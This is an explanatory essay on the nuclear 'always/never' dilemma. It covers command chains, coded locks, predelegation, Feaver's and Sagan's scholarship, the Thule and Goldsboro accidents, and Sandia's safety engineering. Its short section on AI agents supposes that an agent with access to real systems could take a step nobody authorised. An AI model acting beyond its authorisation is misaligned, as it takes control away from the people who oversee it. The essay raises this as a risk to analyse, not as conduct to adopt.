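# The nuclear "always/never" dilemma and its use in writing on AI policy

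## What a nuclear arsenal must always do and must never do

The always/never dilemma is a problem in the control of nuclear weapons. A government that keeps them for deterrence wants them always to work when its leader properly orders their use, and never to go off otherwise. Many measures that help with one aim harm the other. A weapon that a crew can fire within minutes is easier to fire by mistake, but if it is behind several locks, an enemy missile may destroy it before the crew can unlock it. The political scientists Peter Feaver and Scott Sagan wrote the best-known scholarly accounts of the problem. Engineers, military commanders and, more recently, people who write about AI policy also use the phrase, but they do not all mean the same thing by it.

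### Why deterrence needs both demands

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable losses in return. It fails if an adversary thinks it can destroy the arsenal, or cut it off from its leaders, before anyone fires back. In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, a statement to a US Senate committee, Feaver (2017) argued that an adversary who believed this would also have a strong reason to strike first, and early in a crisis. The United States therefore spends large sums on communications that can survive an attack.

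Deterrence also depends on restraint. As Lindsay (2019) pointed out in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, a threatened country has little reason to comply if the weapons may go off whether it complies or not. Preventing unintended detonations therefore serves strategy as well as safety, although the war that a single one might start is reason enough for caution.

The "always" demand is that crews be able to carry out a valid order under all conditions, including after a surprise attack. The "never" demand is that no weapon detonate by accident and that nobody use one without a valid order. An order is valid if it comes from the person entitled to give it, whether or not it is wise.

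Positive control covers the measures that serve the "always" demand, and negative control covers those that serve the "never" demand. Hayes (2026) uses "positive control" this way in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, to mean the assurance that commanders can always use the weapons. But in *Nuclear Surety*, a Department of Defense handbook chapter on the US stockpile, a weapon "under positive control" is one in secure custody, out of the reach of unauthorised people, which is nearly the opposite emphasis. Other writers mean that a human being must directly authorise each use, so readers need to check which meaning an author intends. "Surety" is the US term for the combined safety, security and control of nuclear weapons, though according to a footnote in the same chapter, the US nuclear community has no universally accepted definition of it.

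Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the people, sensors, procedures and links through which warning reaches leaders and orders reach the forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate American systems on the ground, in the air and in space. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes a patchwork that grew over decades without a single design. The same network must stop a false order and carry a real one through the aftermath of an attack.

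### From the president to the crew

Only the president can order US forces to use nuclear weapons, and the president needs nobody else's agreement. Planners built the system mainly for the case where the military has to wake the president with news of an incoming attack. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces what would happen next.

Infrared satellites detect the heat of the missiles' engines almost at once. Ground stations pass the data to the US-Canadian warning command in Colorado, to Strategic Command in Omaha, which runs the US nuclear forces, and to a command centre in the Pentagon. Warning teams judge how confident they are that an attack is under way. Roughly ten minutes after launch, ground radars may also detect the missiles. *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* (Harvey 2019) explains that the system has both kinds of sensor because they rely on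 different physics, so the same fault or natural event is unlikely to cause false readings in both. Meanwhile, increasingly senior officers and officials join an emergency conference. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably bring in the president immediately.

A military aide stays close to the president with a briefcase, the "football", which holds a book of prepared strike options. The president can choose one of them, ask for a different plan if time allows, or wait. To order a strike, the president proves their identity to the Pentagon with codes from a card known as the "biscuit". The Pentagon then sends the coded order, called an Emergency Action Message, to missile control centres, submarines and bombers. Missile crews cannot launch without a code from outside. They decode the message, confirm that it is authentic, unlock any weapons that have coded locks, and launch. If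 an attack has destroyed the command centres on the ground, airborne ones can take over, and one type of aircraft can launch land-based missiles itself.

According to the Congressional Research Service, missiles from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the coast in perhaps half that. Some analysts think the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. Nearly all the checks along the chain of command concern whether the president's order is genuine. Officers may also question whether it is legal, but the Service expects such questions to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. No one below the president has the job of deciding whether a genuine and lawful order is a good idea.

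### Four measures and what each one costs

A permissive action link is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from being armed without the right code. It serves the "never" demand, because a thief or a rogue officer who has the weapon still cannot use it. The drawback is that the code has to reach the crew. If an attack has killed the people who hold the codes, or cut the lines to the unit, the lock prevents the crew from carrying out a lawful order. Entering the code is also one more step that can go wrong when minutes count. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes these locks as delaying unauthorised acts while "facilitating" authorised use, but that is the aim rather than a guaranteed result. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, expects that Russia would remove its locks while mobilising its forces early in a crisis.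 If so, Russian commanders take seriously the risk that the locks could block a lawful launch.

The two-person rule also serves the "never" demand. In its US form, at least two cleared people who understand the task must be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, and each must be able to spot a wrong or unauthorised act by the other. For launches, some countries require two simultaneous actions, or two halves of a code. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *Pressing the Button*, explain its effect by separating authority from ability. One leader may hold the whole authority to order a strike, while the rule splits the physical ability to carry it out among several people. The price is that either member of a pair can stop a valid order, by refusing, by freezing or by being dead. (The U.S. Air Force files both the coded lock and the two-person concept under "positive measures", although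 both are negative control in the sense given above.)

Predelegation, by contrast, serves the "always" demand. Leaders authorize commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances, such as the loss of contact with the capital, so an enemy can no longer prevent retaliation by killing the leadership. But more people can then start a nuclear war, with fewer approvals, and Feaver warns that one of them might act without proper authority or in the confusion of battle.

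The risks depend on when a state gives its forces the ability to fire, which Arceneaux argues every nuclear state must do at some point, whatever it does about formal authority. States that do it in peacetime run a standing risk of accident and unauthorised use. States that do it early in a crisis avoid most of that risk until the crisis comes, but they raise the readiness of their forces just when an adversary is most likely to misread the move. States that wait until late in a crisis are the safest against unwanted use but the most exposed to a first strike. The extreme case is the "dead hand", a system that would launch even if the political leaders were dead. According to Lewis and Tertrais, the Soviet Union never put that concept into practice. Perimetr, the Russian system that people often confuse with it, needs someone to switch it on and keeps a person involved in the decision.

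Launch on warning means firing missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before the incoming warheads land. It serves the "always" demand because missiles in silos, and the links that control them, can be used before the enemy destroys them, so no enemy could plan on destroying the missiles in their silos. The danger is a false warning, and critics note that the United States received several during the Cold War. Defenders reply that the president can always wait, and that advisers today would be unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out Russian attack. That reply has some force, but it relies on good judgment within a few minutes, which the critics doubt. Harvey gives a stronger reason to wait, since submarines at sea would survive a surprise attack and could still retaliate.

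Launch on warning also exposes a gap in the definitions. A president who orders a launch in response to a false alarm gives a valid order. No weapon has gone off by accident and no one has acted without authority, so on a strict reading the "never" demand has been met, even though a nuclear war has begun by mistake. Critics call such a war "accidental or inadvertent", and it is natural to count it as a failure of "never". It is a different failure from a broken lock or a rogue officer, though, and better authentication does not prevent it.

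### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose every order to fire must pass a check, such as an officer comparing codes or an electronic lock. The check wrongly passes 10% of invalid orders and wrongly blocks 2% of valid ones. If there is more than one check, suppose each makes its mistakes independently of the others.

If an order must pass three such checks, an invalid order gets through with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. A valid order gets through with probability 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 94.1%, so the checks block about 5.9% of valid orders.

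A commander who finds a 5.9% failure rate too high might add a second, independent path of three checks, so that the weapon fires if either path approves. A valid order then fails only when both paths block it, about 0.35% of the time (0.059 × 0.059). But an invalid order now has two chances of approval, which doubles the share approved to about 0.2%.

The final case returns to a single path but improves the checks, so that each wrongly blocks only 0.1% of valid orders and catches invalid ones at least as well as before.

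| Arrangement | Invalid orders passed | Valid orders blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 10% | 2% |
| Three checks in series | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| Two paths of three checks | about 0.2% | about 0.35% |
| Three improved checks in series | 0.1% | about 0.3% |

This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. A forger with stolen codes would get past every check that compares codes, and one explosion could cut both paths. Still, real planners have to multiply probabilities in the same way. Hayes gives the example of a missile that works 90% of the time and a crew that receives and acts on a valid order 85% of the time, which together succeed only 76.5% of the time.

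### Three claims that are easy to confuse

One claim is that the two demands conflict at a given level of technology. In the example, if the quality of the checks stays fixed, adding a check in series blocks more valid orders, and adding a path passes more invalid ones. The claim applies only to designs that already make good use of their checks, because a poor design can be improved on both measures. If the six checks in the two paths were instead combined under a rule that any four must approve, about 0.13% of invalid orders would pass and about 0.015% of valid ones would fail. Both figures are lower than with the two paths. Changing the rule to require five approvals would then block more valid orders, and requiring only three would pass more invalid ones.

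A second claim is that better technology can ease the conflict. In the table, the design in the last row does better than the two-path design on both counts. US weapons, for example, carry sensors that prevent detonation unless the weapon goes through the spin, changes in altitude and other physical effects of an actual delivery, which a weapon that falls off a trolley does not. The sensors guard against accidents and seem to hinder a crew with a valid order very little. Feaver told the Senate committee that earlier leaders had found improvements that did not worsen the dilemma, and urged the present ones to look for more. Lindsay accepts that digital systems could help with both demands, but only with more complicated failures and more places for an attacker to get in. In the example, a new device might lower each check's error rate but also make the checks no longer independent, and the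 figures in the table would then make the design look far more reliable than it is.

The third claim is that no system can meet both demands perfectly. If every check sometimes errs, no finite number of checks can bring both kinds of error to zero. Either demand can be met alone, since a weapon that nobody can fire satisfies "never" and a weapon that fires on any order satisfies "always". The claim does not limit how small the remaining risks can become, or imply that reducing one kind of error must increase the other. Evidence that a new technology reduces both kinds of error therefore supports the second claim without refuting the third, and evidence that some risk always remains does not show that the technology makes anything worse.

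### AI models and AI agents

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training. During training, an algorithm adjusts a very large set of numbers until the program's outputs fit examples or score well on tasks. Programmers do not write the rules the model follows, and often cannot say exactly why it gave a particular answer. The large language models behind chatbots take in text, and often images, and produce text. An AI agent is a model combined with software that lets it act. The software gives the model a goal, carries out the actions it selects, such as running a program or sending a message, and feeds back the results, repeating this until the task is finished or someone stops it. A model that sorts satellite data for a warning officer adds one more fallible check to a chain of command, but an agent with access to working systems can itself take a step that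 nobody authorised.

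## How scholars of civilian control and nuclear accidents framed the dilemma

The scholarly account of the always/never dilemma rests mainly on two books. In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), Feaver wrote about civilian control of American nuclear weapons and worried mostly about who gets to decide. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan wrote about accidents with these weapons and doubted that any organisation could do what the decision-makers asked of it. Arceneaux (2021), in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, still considered their frameworks the most direct attempts to explain how states control nuclear weapons.

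### Feaver's third demand

Feaver was more exact than most later writers about how each of the two demands can fail, and Arceneaux (2015) sets out his distinctions in *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations*. Feaver used "preemption" for an attack that destroys the weapons and "decapitation" for one that destroys the command centres. Accidents can come from sloppy handling or a faulty design. Officers who use a weapon without permission need not be mad or disloyal, since a field commander about to lose a battle might fire to avoid defeat.

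Feaver added a third demand to "always" and "never". Political leaders also wanted civilians to control nuclear weapons much more closely than other arms. Feaver and Geers (2017) call the three demands a "trilemma" in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, a later chapter comparing nuclear weapons with cyber operations.

The "never" demand can be met without full civilian control over the use of nuclear weapons. Suppose a president signs instructions that allow a general to fire if an attack destroys Washington, and the general later does so in exactly those circumstances. The launch doesn't breach the "never" demand, because the general had authority, but no civilian has judged whether that particular war was worth fighting.

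Under what Feaver called assertive control, civilian leaders keep the decision to use nuclear weapons by holding on to the weapons, the codes or the power to give orders. Under delegative control, they hand some of these to the military in advance and trust officers to respect the limits. Most real arrangements fall between the two. Assertive control usually favours "never" and delegative control "always". *Guarding the Guardians* applies the distinction to the president, who has the legal authority, to senior officers who may fire without asking, and to the junior officers who physically hold the weapons.

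Predelegation is the most awkward case. On paper it respects civilian control, since the president can write the conditions as tightly as he likes and officers who follow them act lawfully. It also costs almost nothing, whereas communications that could survive every conceivable attack would be ruinously expensive. But Feaver and Geers point out that in practice the general must be able to act without hearing from the capital, so a launch cannot depend on a code from there. The crews must also accept the general's order as genuine. A general with that much power could make an unauthorised order look authorised to everyone below him. Checks on an order's authenticity would then be useless, and the country would be relying on the general's integrity.

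### Who held the bombs

*Guarding the Guardians* draws its main historical evidence from custody, meaning who physically kept the weapons. Its chapters describe how civilian custody took shape in 1945–47, passed its first test in 1948–49, began to give way in 1950 and had become delegative control by 1958. Assertive control then revived between 1959 and 1962. Most of the steps up to 1960 also appear in the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy)'s *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a top-secret study that the government later released with many deletions.

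In 1946 Congress gave the bombs to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, and allowed the president to transfer them to the armed forces. The military soon objected. General Brereton, who chaired the committee that linked the services to the Commission, argued that the forces could not be ready to use the bombs unless they held them. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, replied that the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain and needed regular inspection by specialists. Both sides were appealing to the "always" demand, Brereton because crews had to be able to reach the bombs quickly and Bradbury because the bombs had to work.

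The Soviet blockade of Berlin brought the dispute over custody of atomic weapons to President Truman. He had sent bombers to Europe, but their atomic weapons stayed in the United States. In July 1948 his defense secretary, James Forrestal, asked him to give the military custody. Truman refused and said publicly that custody, like the rest of the atomic programme, was "the proper function of the civil authorities".

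Civilian custody was already weak in practice. At one storage site, eleven Commission employees worked alongside about 500 military personnel. Early bombs had removable nuclear cores, so civilians could keep the cores while the military kept everything else. After the Korean War began in 1950, Truman let the services keep bombs without their cores in Britain, on Guam and aboard aircraft carriers. In April 1951 he also released a small number of cores to the military. Gordon Dean, the Commission's chairman, had hoped to give his views first, but Truman had already made up his mind.

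Transfers to the military sped up under President Eisenhower, who in June 1953 approved enough cores to match the bombs already deployed at sea and on bases under full American control. From 1955 the Commission kept custody of deployed weapons only if their yield was above 600 kilotons, roughly forty times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Even this limited custody hampered the bombers. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson complained in 1956 that a bomber that left a threatened base without its core would have to return to a base before it could attack. A practice alert in 1955 had also revealed serious delays in releasing weapons to the military.

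Eisenhower responded by arranging for the military to receive all finished weapons automatically in an emergency. The Commission also agreed to appoint military officers as its "custodians", so custody remained civilian in law even though officers replaced most of the civilians. By 1959 the Defense Department had custody of all the weapons at its own sites. A short history of the dispute, which the White House aide Belk attached to his 1961 *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, put the Commission's remaining share of the stockpile at under 10%.

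The same paper describes a dispute over training that fits the always/never conflict better than custody does. The Commission feared that training crews with real weapons could lead to an accidental nuclear explosion, so it recommended dummies. The Joint Chiefs of Staff answered that only real weapons would keep the forces ready enough, and that the safety features were adequate. Eisenhower approved the military's proposal in November 1960.

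The custody record strongly supports one of Feaver's points, that readiness usually won when it conflicted with civilian custody, and that crises hastened the outcome. The record is weaker evidence that moving the bombs to the military made unauthorised use more likely. Nobody used one without permission in those years, so the extra risk, if there was any, cannot be measured from the history. Readiness was also not the only pressure to transfer the bombs. The stockpile grew from about 13 weapons in 1947 to thousands at hundreds of sites, and the Commission did not have the staff to look after them on its own.

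The revival of assertive control depended on permissive action links, locks that let soldiers keep a weapon while a higher authority kept the code. That authority could then control the weapon without having custody of it. President Kennedy ordered such locks for American weapons in Europe in June 1962. Members of Congress had pressed for them, as Feaver reminded the Senate in 2017. He had worked with Peter Stein on a 1987 book about the locks.

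Custody of nuclear weapons did not by itself give the military permission to fire them, but several commanders also had that permission. According to Feaver and Geers, as many as seven senior commanders could launch nuclear weapons on their own authority at some time between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. General Lauris Norstad, NATO's commander during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, had prior authority to use them if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe. In 1976 the government reportedly planned to withdraw some or all of these permissions. Much of the record was still secret when Feaver wrote about this in 1992. Papers released from 1998 onwards confirmed the practice and showed that it went beyond defensive weapons. One plan provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing.

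### A prediction that failed in South Asia

In *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations*, an article published around the same time as the book, Feaver turned the American experience into a general framework for countries whose arrangements were still secret. He expected leaders to delegate control where an attack might leave little time to respond, and where good relations between civilians and the military let them trust their officers. He expected leaders who feared a coup to keep control.

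Arceneaux compared this with India and Pakistan in a 2015 paper and found nearly the reverse. India has had no attempted coup since independence, so it would be expected to delegate control. But it kept its warheads separate from its missiles, spread the components among civilian agencies, and required two codes to be entered at the same time to arm a warhead. Pakistan would be expected to hold control tightly because the army has ruled it for long periods. Yet its crews could assemble weapons quickly, the weapons had fewer technical locks, and there were reports that field commanders might receive authority to fire in a crisis. Pakistani officials also feared that American locks could disable their arsenal.

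Arceneaux argues that a politically powerful military gets the procedures it prefers, and that militaries prefer procedures that allow a fast response. Time pressure explained little of the difference between the two countries.

This is a setback for Feaver's prediction, though two countries are a small sample and his terms fit Pakistan poorly. In contrasting assertive with delegative control, he assumed that civilians either hold the weapons or hand them over, but in Pakistan generals often were the government. The dilemma itself still applies, because both countries had to choose between the two demands, even though Feaver was wrong about what would drive their choice.

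### The idea before the phrase

Officials and scholars had described the conflict long before 1992. In 1978 the official custody history described quick reaction and swift release as "not by any means compatible" with safety against accidental detonation or launch. In 1976 the political scientist George Quester raised a similar problem in testimony to Congress, which Lewis and Tertrais quote. He asked whether the country could control its president more tightly without weakening deterrence or loosening its control over the military. His question is close to Feaver's trilemma, except that Quester also counted the president among the people who need controlling.

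In the 1980s a group of analysts focused on attacks on the command system. John Steinbruner warned in "Nuclear Decapitation" (1981–82) that fewer than 100 well-aimed Soviet warheads could leave the United States unable to direct its forces. Bruce Blair argued in *Strategic Command and Control* (1985) that strategists had spent years counting the missiles that would survive an attack and had neglected whether anyone could order their use.

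Paul Bracken's *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983) connects this danger with the opposite one. As forces go on alert, the practical ability to fire spreads to more people. Bracken compared the president in such a crisis to a safety catch on many triggers that other people could pull. An enemy who destroyed the capital might therefore cause the weapons to be fired instead of preventing their use.

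These writers considered both demands and used the terms positive and negative control for them. Narang (2020), reviewing the field, cites in his notes a 1987 volume that Steinbruner edited with Ashton Carter and Charles Zraket, as well as Feaver and Sagan. But later scholars cite Feaver for the phrase "always/never". Narang refers in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* to what Feaver "called the always/never problem", and Lewis and Tertrais write that he "famously termed" it a dilemma.

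Feaver may not have invented the phrase. Sagan, writing a year after *Guarding the Guardians*, credited him only with having "used" it. Weapons engineers use the same words, and he may have picked them up from people who worked with the weapons. In his Senate statement, Feaver himself referred to what "might be called" the always/never dilemma. The 1992 book is the earliest scholarly source these later authors lead to. The phrase has since come into general use, and a summary of Arceneaux's essay on strategic stability introduces it as the established name for the problem without crediting anyone.

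### Sagan's test of two theories

Sagan asked whether the people in the chain of command can avoid an accident when all of them are loyal and want to avoid one. Scholars of organisations had given two answers.

High reliability theorists, several of them at Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other dangerous operations that had remarkably few accidents. They concluded that an organisation can be very safe if its leaders make safety a priority, provide backups, train people thoroughly and learn from mistakes. The sociologist Charles Perrow took the opposing view in *Normal Accidents* (1984). In some systems, he argued, the parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. He concluded that such systems will sooner or later have a serious accident, however careful the staff are. He called these accidents "normal"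 because they are built into the system, not because they are frequent.

Sagan developed Perrow's theory by adding organisational politics. The units of a large organisation have their own interests, such as keeping their budgets, careers and missions, and these affect what they report and how much risk they accept. The two theories therefore make different predictions about the same safety measures.

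| Measure | High reliability theory | Normal accident theory, with Sagan's additions |
|---|---|---|
| Backup systems | One part catches another's failure | Backups add complexity, may fail together and encourage people to take more risks |
| Strict discipline | Crews follow safe procedures | Loyalty to the unit may lead crews to hide errors |
| Learning from incidents | The organisation finds the fault and corrects it | Secrecy and fear of blame obscure the cause |

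Sagan chose the American nuclear forces as a hard test for Perrow's side, because if high reliability theory held anywhere, it should have held there. Their leaders badly wanted to prevent an accident, had money for backups and could impose stricter discipline than any private company. Since no accidental nuclear war had taken place, Sagan searched formerly classified archives for near misses to see whether the safeguards had worked as the theory expected. The cases included the alert during the Cuban missile crisis, a bomber crash in Greenland and the false warnings of 1979 and 1980.

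### The bomber over Thule

The United States had a large radar at Thule in Greenland to detect missiles coming over the Arctic. If commanders lost contact with the radar, they would need to know whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it or a communications line had failed. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bomber force, therefore kept a B-52 circling near the base so that its crew could look down and report. The plane also belonged to the force that stayed airborne in case of a surprise attack, so it carried four thermonuclear bombs.

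On 21 January 1968, foam cushions that a crew member had stowed near a heating vent caught fire. Smoke filled the cabin, the electrical power failed and the crew bailed out. One of the seven men died. The plane crashed on the sea ice about seven miles from the base. The conventional explosive in all four bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

Sagan asked what would have happened if the plane had crashed a few miles away, on the radar. The crash would have silenced the radar and destroyed the bomber whose crew was supposed to explain such a silence, so a plane meant to prevent a false alarm could have caused one. If one of the bombs had also gone off with a nuclear yield, sensors at the base would have reported the flash, and officers in Colorado would have seen roughly what they expected to see in a Soviet surprise attack. Each channel was there to correct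 errors in the others, yet a single cabin fire could have affected all of them. The calculation in the previous section assumed that checks fail independently, which was not true at Thule.

How alarming this is depends on the odds of the steps that did not happen. The last step was probably the least likely, because the bombs' designers had tried to prevent an accidental detonation of the conventional explosive from setting off a nuclear one. At Thule, the conventional explosives in all four bombs detonated without causing a nuclear explosion. A high reliability theorist can fairly claim that as a success, but it was luck that the plane missed the radar.

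The Thule case also fits poorly with the idea that organisations learn from their mistakes. Two years earlier, another B-52 had crashed near Palomares in Spain, and two of its bombs had scattered plutonium. The Air Force still kept carrying nuclear weapons on routine airborne alert until after the Thule crash. The warning system later had similar trouble. In November 1979 a training scenario appeared on live warning screens as a Soviet attack, and the following June a faulty computer chip produced false warnings twice within a few days.

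### What a clean record can prove

There has been no accidental or unauthorised nuclear detonation, and a Hudson Institute paper on decision time notes that no false alarm has set off a nuclear war either. It adds that past false alarms are hard to interpret. Someone who thinks the system is safe can treat each one as a case where the safeguards worked.

Suppose the chance of an accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion had been 1% in every year from 1945 to 1990, independently of the other years. The chance of getting through all 45 years without one would be about 64%. At 2% a year it would be about 40%, and at 5% about 10%. The absence of such an explosion is therefore decent evidence against a risk as high as 5% a year, but it does little to distinguish a risk of 1% from one of 0.01%. Over a century, the chance of at least one explosion would be about 63% at the higher of those two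 rates and about 1% at the lower.

This is why Sagan relied on near misses, which can reveal how close the system came to an accident if one asks in each case whether a planned safeguard or something else prevented it. In his reading, individuals' good judgment and plain luck often prevented accidents that the theory expects the organisation to prevent. Sagan still judged the military fairly generously. He wrote that it had been less successful than people knew but more successful than anyone should reasonably have expected, because organisations that were not incompetent had been "asked to do the impossible" by the political authorities.

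Sagan judged it impossible to meet both demands in full. Under "always", political leaders wanted forces that could strike a huge range of Soviet targets at a moment's notice, on any day of the year, whether the United States attacked first or had already suffered a nuclear attack. Under "never", Sagan included any serious accident with a nuclear weapon, as well as accidental detonation and unauthorised use. By that standard Thule was a failure even though no bomb produced a nuclear explosion, so the absence of accidental nuclear explosions does not refute his claim. Perfect safety may be out of reach, but Sagan thought a radical change in the posture of the arsenal could reduce the danger, which amounts to relaxing the "always" requirement.

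Sagan's argument implies that civilian control has limits. In Feaver's framework, a president who has delegated too much authority can fix the problem by taking it back. But a civilian agency guarding the same weapons would still have to rely on backups that might fail together and staff who might hide mistakes. Feaver later came some way towards this view. In his Senate statement he described a "paradox of control": the more tightly senior commanders restrict their subordinates, the more reason subordinates have to find workarounds that their superiors may not know about or fully understand.

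### Five elements for comparing later uses

Together these authors supply five elements, and later writers who use the phrase may keep all of them or only a few. The second element makes the problem a dilemma, because without it a good enough engineer could satisfy both "always" and "never".

| Element | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Both demands, "always" and "never" | Feaver states them as a pair; the earlier command studies had them as positive and negative control |
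| A conflict between them, so that measures for one can harm the other | Feaver, with earlier versions in the 1978 custody history and in Bracken |
| Civilian authority over the decision to use the weapons | Feaver, who makes it a separate demand; Quester raised a related problem in 1976 |
| An enemy who attacks the command system | Steinbruner, Bracken and Blair; Feaver includes it as decapitation |
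| Organisations with interests of their own, which affect what they report and what risks they run | Sagan, building on Perrow; Feaver's custody history contains examples |

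## How weapons engineers and commanders turned the phrase into measured requirements

Sandia National Laboratories engineers the switches, sensors and firing systems that surround the nuclear explosive in American weapons. Its fact sheet *Sandia's Nuclear Weapons Mission* treats "always" as a requirement for reliability and "never" as an equally strict requirement for safety and security, and does not mention any conflict between them.

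It is unclear when Sandia's engineers began to use the phrase "always/never", but they were using it by 2010, when the laboratory completed a documentary called *Always/Never*. Stevens (2001), a retired Sandia safety engineer, organised his internal history, *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, around "safety, security and control" and did not use "always/never" in any heading. But a formal history might leave out shop talk, and the Department of Defense handbook describes the "always/never rule" as a colloquial expression among insiders. Another Sandia engineer, Weaver, cites Feaver's *Guarding the Guardians* for the phrase in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, so some of the engineers may have learned it from Feaver.

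### The film and the book

Sandia's 143-minute film covers the period from 1945 to the end of the Cold War. The government released it in 2014 after a freedom of information request, and Burr (2014) reviewed it for the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified records. In one interview, the physicist Harold Agnew recalls visiting a European air base in 1960, where German pilots had American nuclear bombs on their planes and a young American soldier stood guard. Agnew told the soldier to shoot at the bombs if the pilots tried to take off without permission. The film then covers the coded locks that Sandia developed for such weapons, followed by bomber accidents and how the arsenal could survive an attack.

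Burr thought the film much better than ordinary public relations, but noted that it omits launch on warning and the 1980 explosion of a Titan II missile in Arkansas, and barely covers predelegation after 1959. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said most of his interview had been cut. He told Burr that control of the most destructive weapons had leaned "much more strongly toward always" for decades. Most of the omitted topics concern people and orders, which are harder for a laboratory to present as problems it has solved.

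The journalist Eric Schlosser brought the phrase to general readers in *Command and Control* (2013), which alternates between the Arkansas explosion and a history of weapon safety. The President and the Bomb, an online bibliography, notes the attention he gave to Sandia's engineers. The definition quoted in Newsday's review concerns the weapon itself, which would ideally always detonate when it was supposed to and never otherwise. Schlosser used a wider version in a 2014 magazine article, republished by Common Dreams (2014), where the dilemma is that the systems that keep weapons available in wartime may differ from those that prevent unauthorised use in peacetime. He credited nobody for the phrase.

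Schlosser describes how the Air Force and the Navy resisted coded locks on their own weapons for years because a missing code might stop them from firing in an emergency. One Air Force general also warned that saboteurs could use the locks to disable the entire Minuteman missile force.

### Three limits on accidental detonation

Engineers expressed "never" as a maximum probability. Weaver describes an early Pentagon study that assumed the public would tolerate nuclear accidents about as often as major natural disasters. It recommended a maximum chance of accidental explosion of one in 100,000 per year for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 per year for atomic bombs. By the late 1960s there were several such figures, and it was often unclear whether they applied to one weapon or all of them, and to a year or a weapon's lifetime. Some analysts calculated the chance of an explosion given that an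 accident had already happened, while others included the chance of the accident.

In 1968 Carl Walske, the defense secretary's assistant for atomic energy, set the limits and the units for measuring them. The Department of Defense handbook gives essentially the same limits today.

| Situation | Event | Highest permitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions, before the enabling and arming signals | Nuclear detonation | One in a billion per weapon lifetime |
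| An accident or other abnormal conditions, before the enabling signals | Nuclear detonation | One in a million per accident or exposure |
| The high explosive goes off from a single point | Nuclear yield above that of four pounds of TNT | One in a million |

Normal conditions include expected heat, cold and vibration, and a two-inch drop in a shipping container. Abnormal conditions include plane crashes, fires, lightning and bullets. The third limit is the one-point safety rule. A warhead's conventional explosive has to detonate at several points at once to squeeze the nuclear core as the design intends. A bullet or a crash is likely to set it off at only one point, and the rule requires that the core then produce no significant nuclear yield.

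For a stockpile of 10,000 weapons, the first limit allows a total chance of about one in 100,000 over all their lifetimes. The second limit does not restrict the number of accidents. If the Air Force stops flying armed bombers on routine alert, the danger to the public falls, but each bomb is no closer to meeting the standard.

The first two limits also stop applying once the right signals arrive. If a rogue crew sends those signals, or a president orders a launch because of a false warning, the weapon can detonate without breaching either limit. The limits cover only nuclear explosions, so the Thule crash did not breach them, even though it was a failure of "never" by Sagan's standard.

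### Keeping stray electricity from the detonators

Crews once kept the nuclear core of a bomb apart from the explosive until shortly before use. In the late 1950s designers began to seal the core inside. Sealed weapons needed less maintenance and were ready sooner, but only switches and sensors prevented an accident from causing a nuclear explosion. Many of the switches responded to a 28-volt signal from the aircraft, and loose wires in a crash could supply the same voltage.

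In January 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs. Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, later concluded that the break-up and fall had damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb. A single low-voltage switch had prevented an explosion. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) explains that an accidental drop creates essentially the same conditions as a deliberate one, so a sensor that detects a fall does not prove that anyone meant to use the bomb.

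Sandia's engineers then tested components in fires and crushing impacts. Circuit boards melted and formed new connections, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. The engineers stopped assuming that damaged parts would fail harmlessly and designed a system in which certain parts would fail in a known order.

The detonators and the device that powers them sit inside a barrier that blocks electricity. Engineers call this isolation. A strong link is a switch in that barrier that lets energy through only after it receives a particular pattern of long and short pulses, chosen because lightning or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce it. A wrong pattern locks the switch in its safe position. Modern weapons have two strong links. A person must enter the pattern for one, which the weapon does not store. The other usually gets its pattern from sensors that detect the expected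 flight path.

A weak link is a part that the weapon needs to detonate, built to fail under fairly mild accident conditions. Designers try to place it beside a strong link so that both are exposed to the same heat or impact. In a fuel fire, the strong links and the barrier keep electricity out until the weak link fails, which leaves the weapon permanently unable to detonate. If the fire later melts the barrier, stray current can get in but can no longer set off a nuclear explosion. Designers do not have to predict exactly how a fire will develop, as long as the weak link always fails before the strong links and the barrier do.

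Each of these parts must also work in war. The Army objected in the late 1950s that an extra switch on missile warheads would make them less reliable. Weaver calls this a "perceived" trade-off that held back safety, but the trade-off was sometimes real. In the 1960s a safety mechanism in the W-47 submarine warhead caused so much trouble that the Navy had almost no confidence in the weapon, and the government eventually had to replace all the W-47s.

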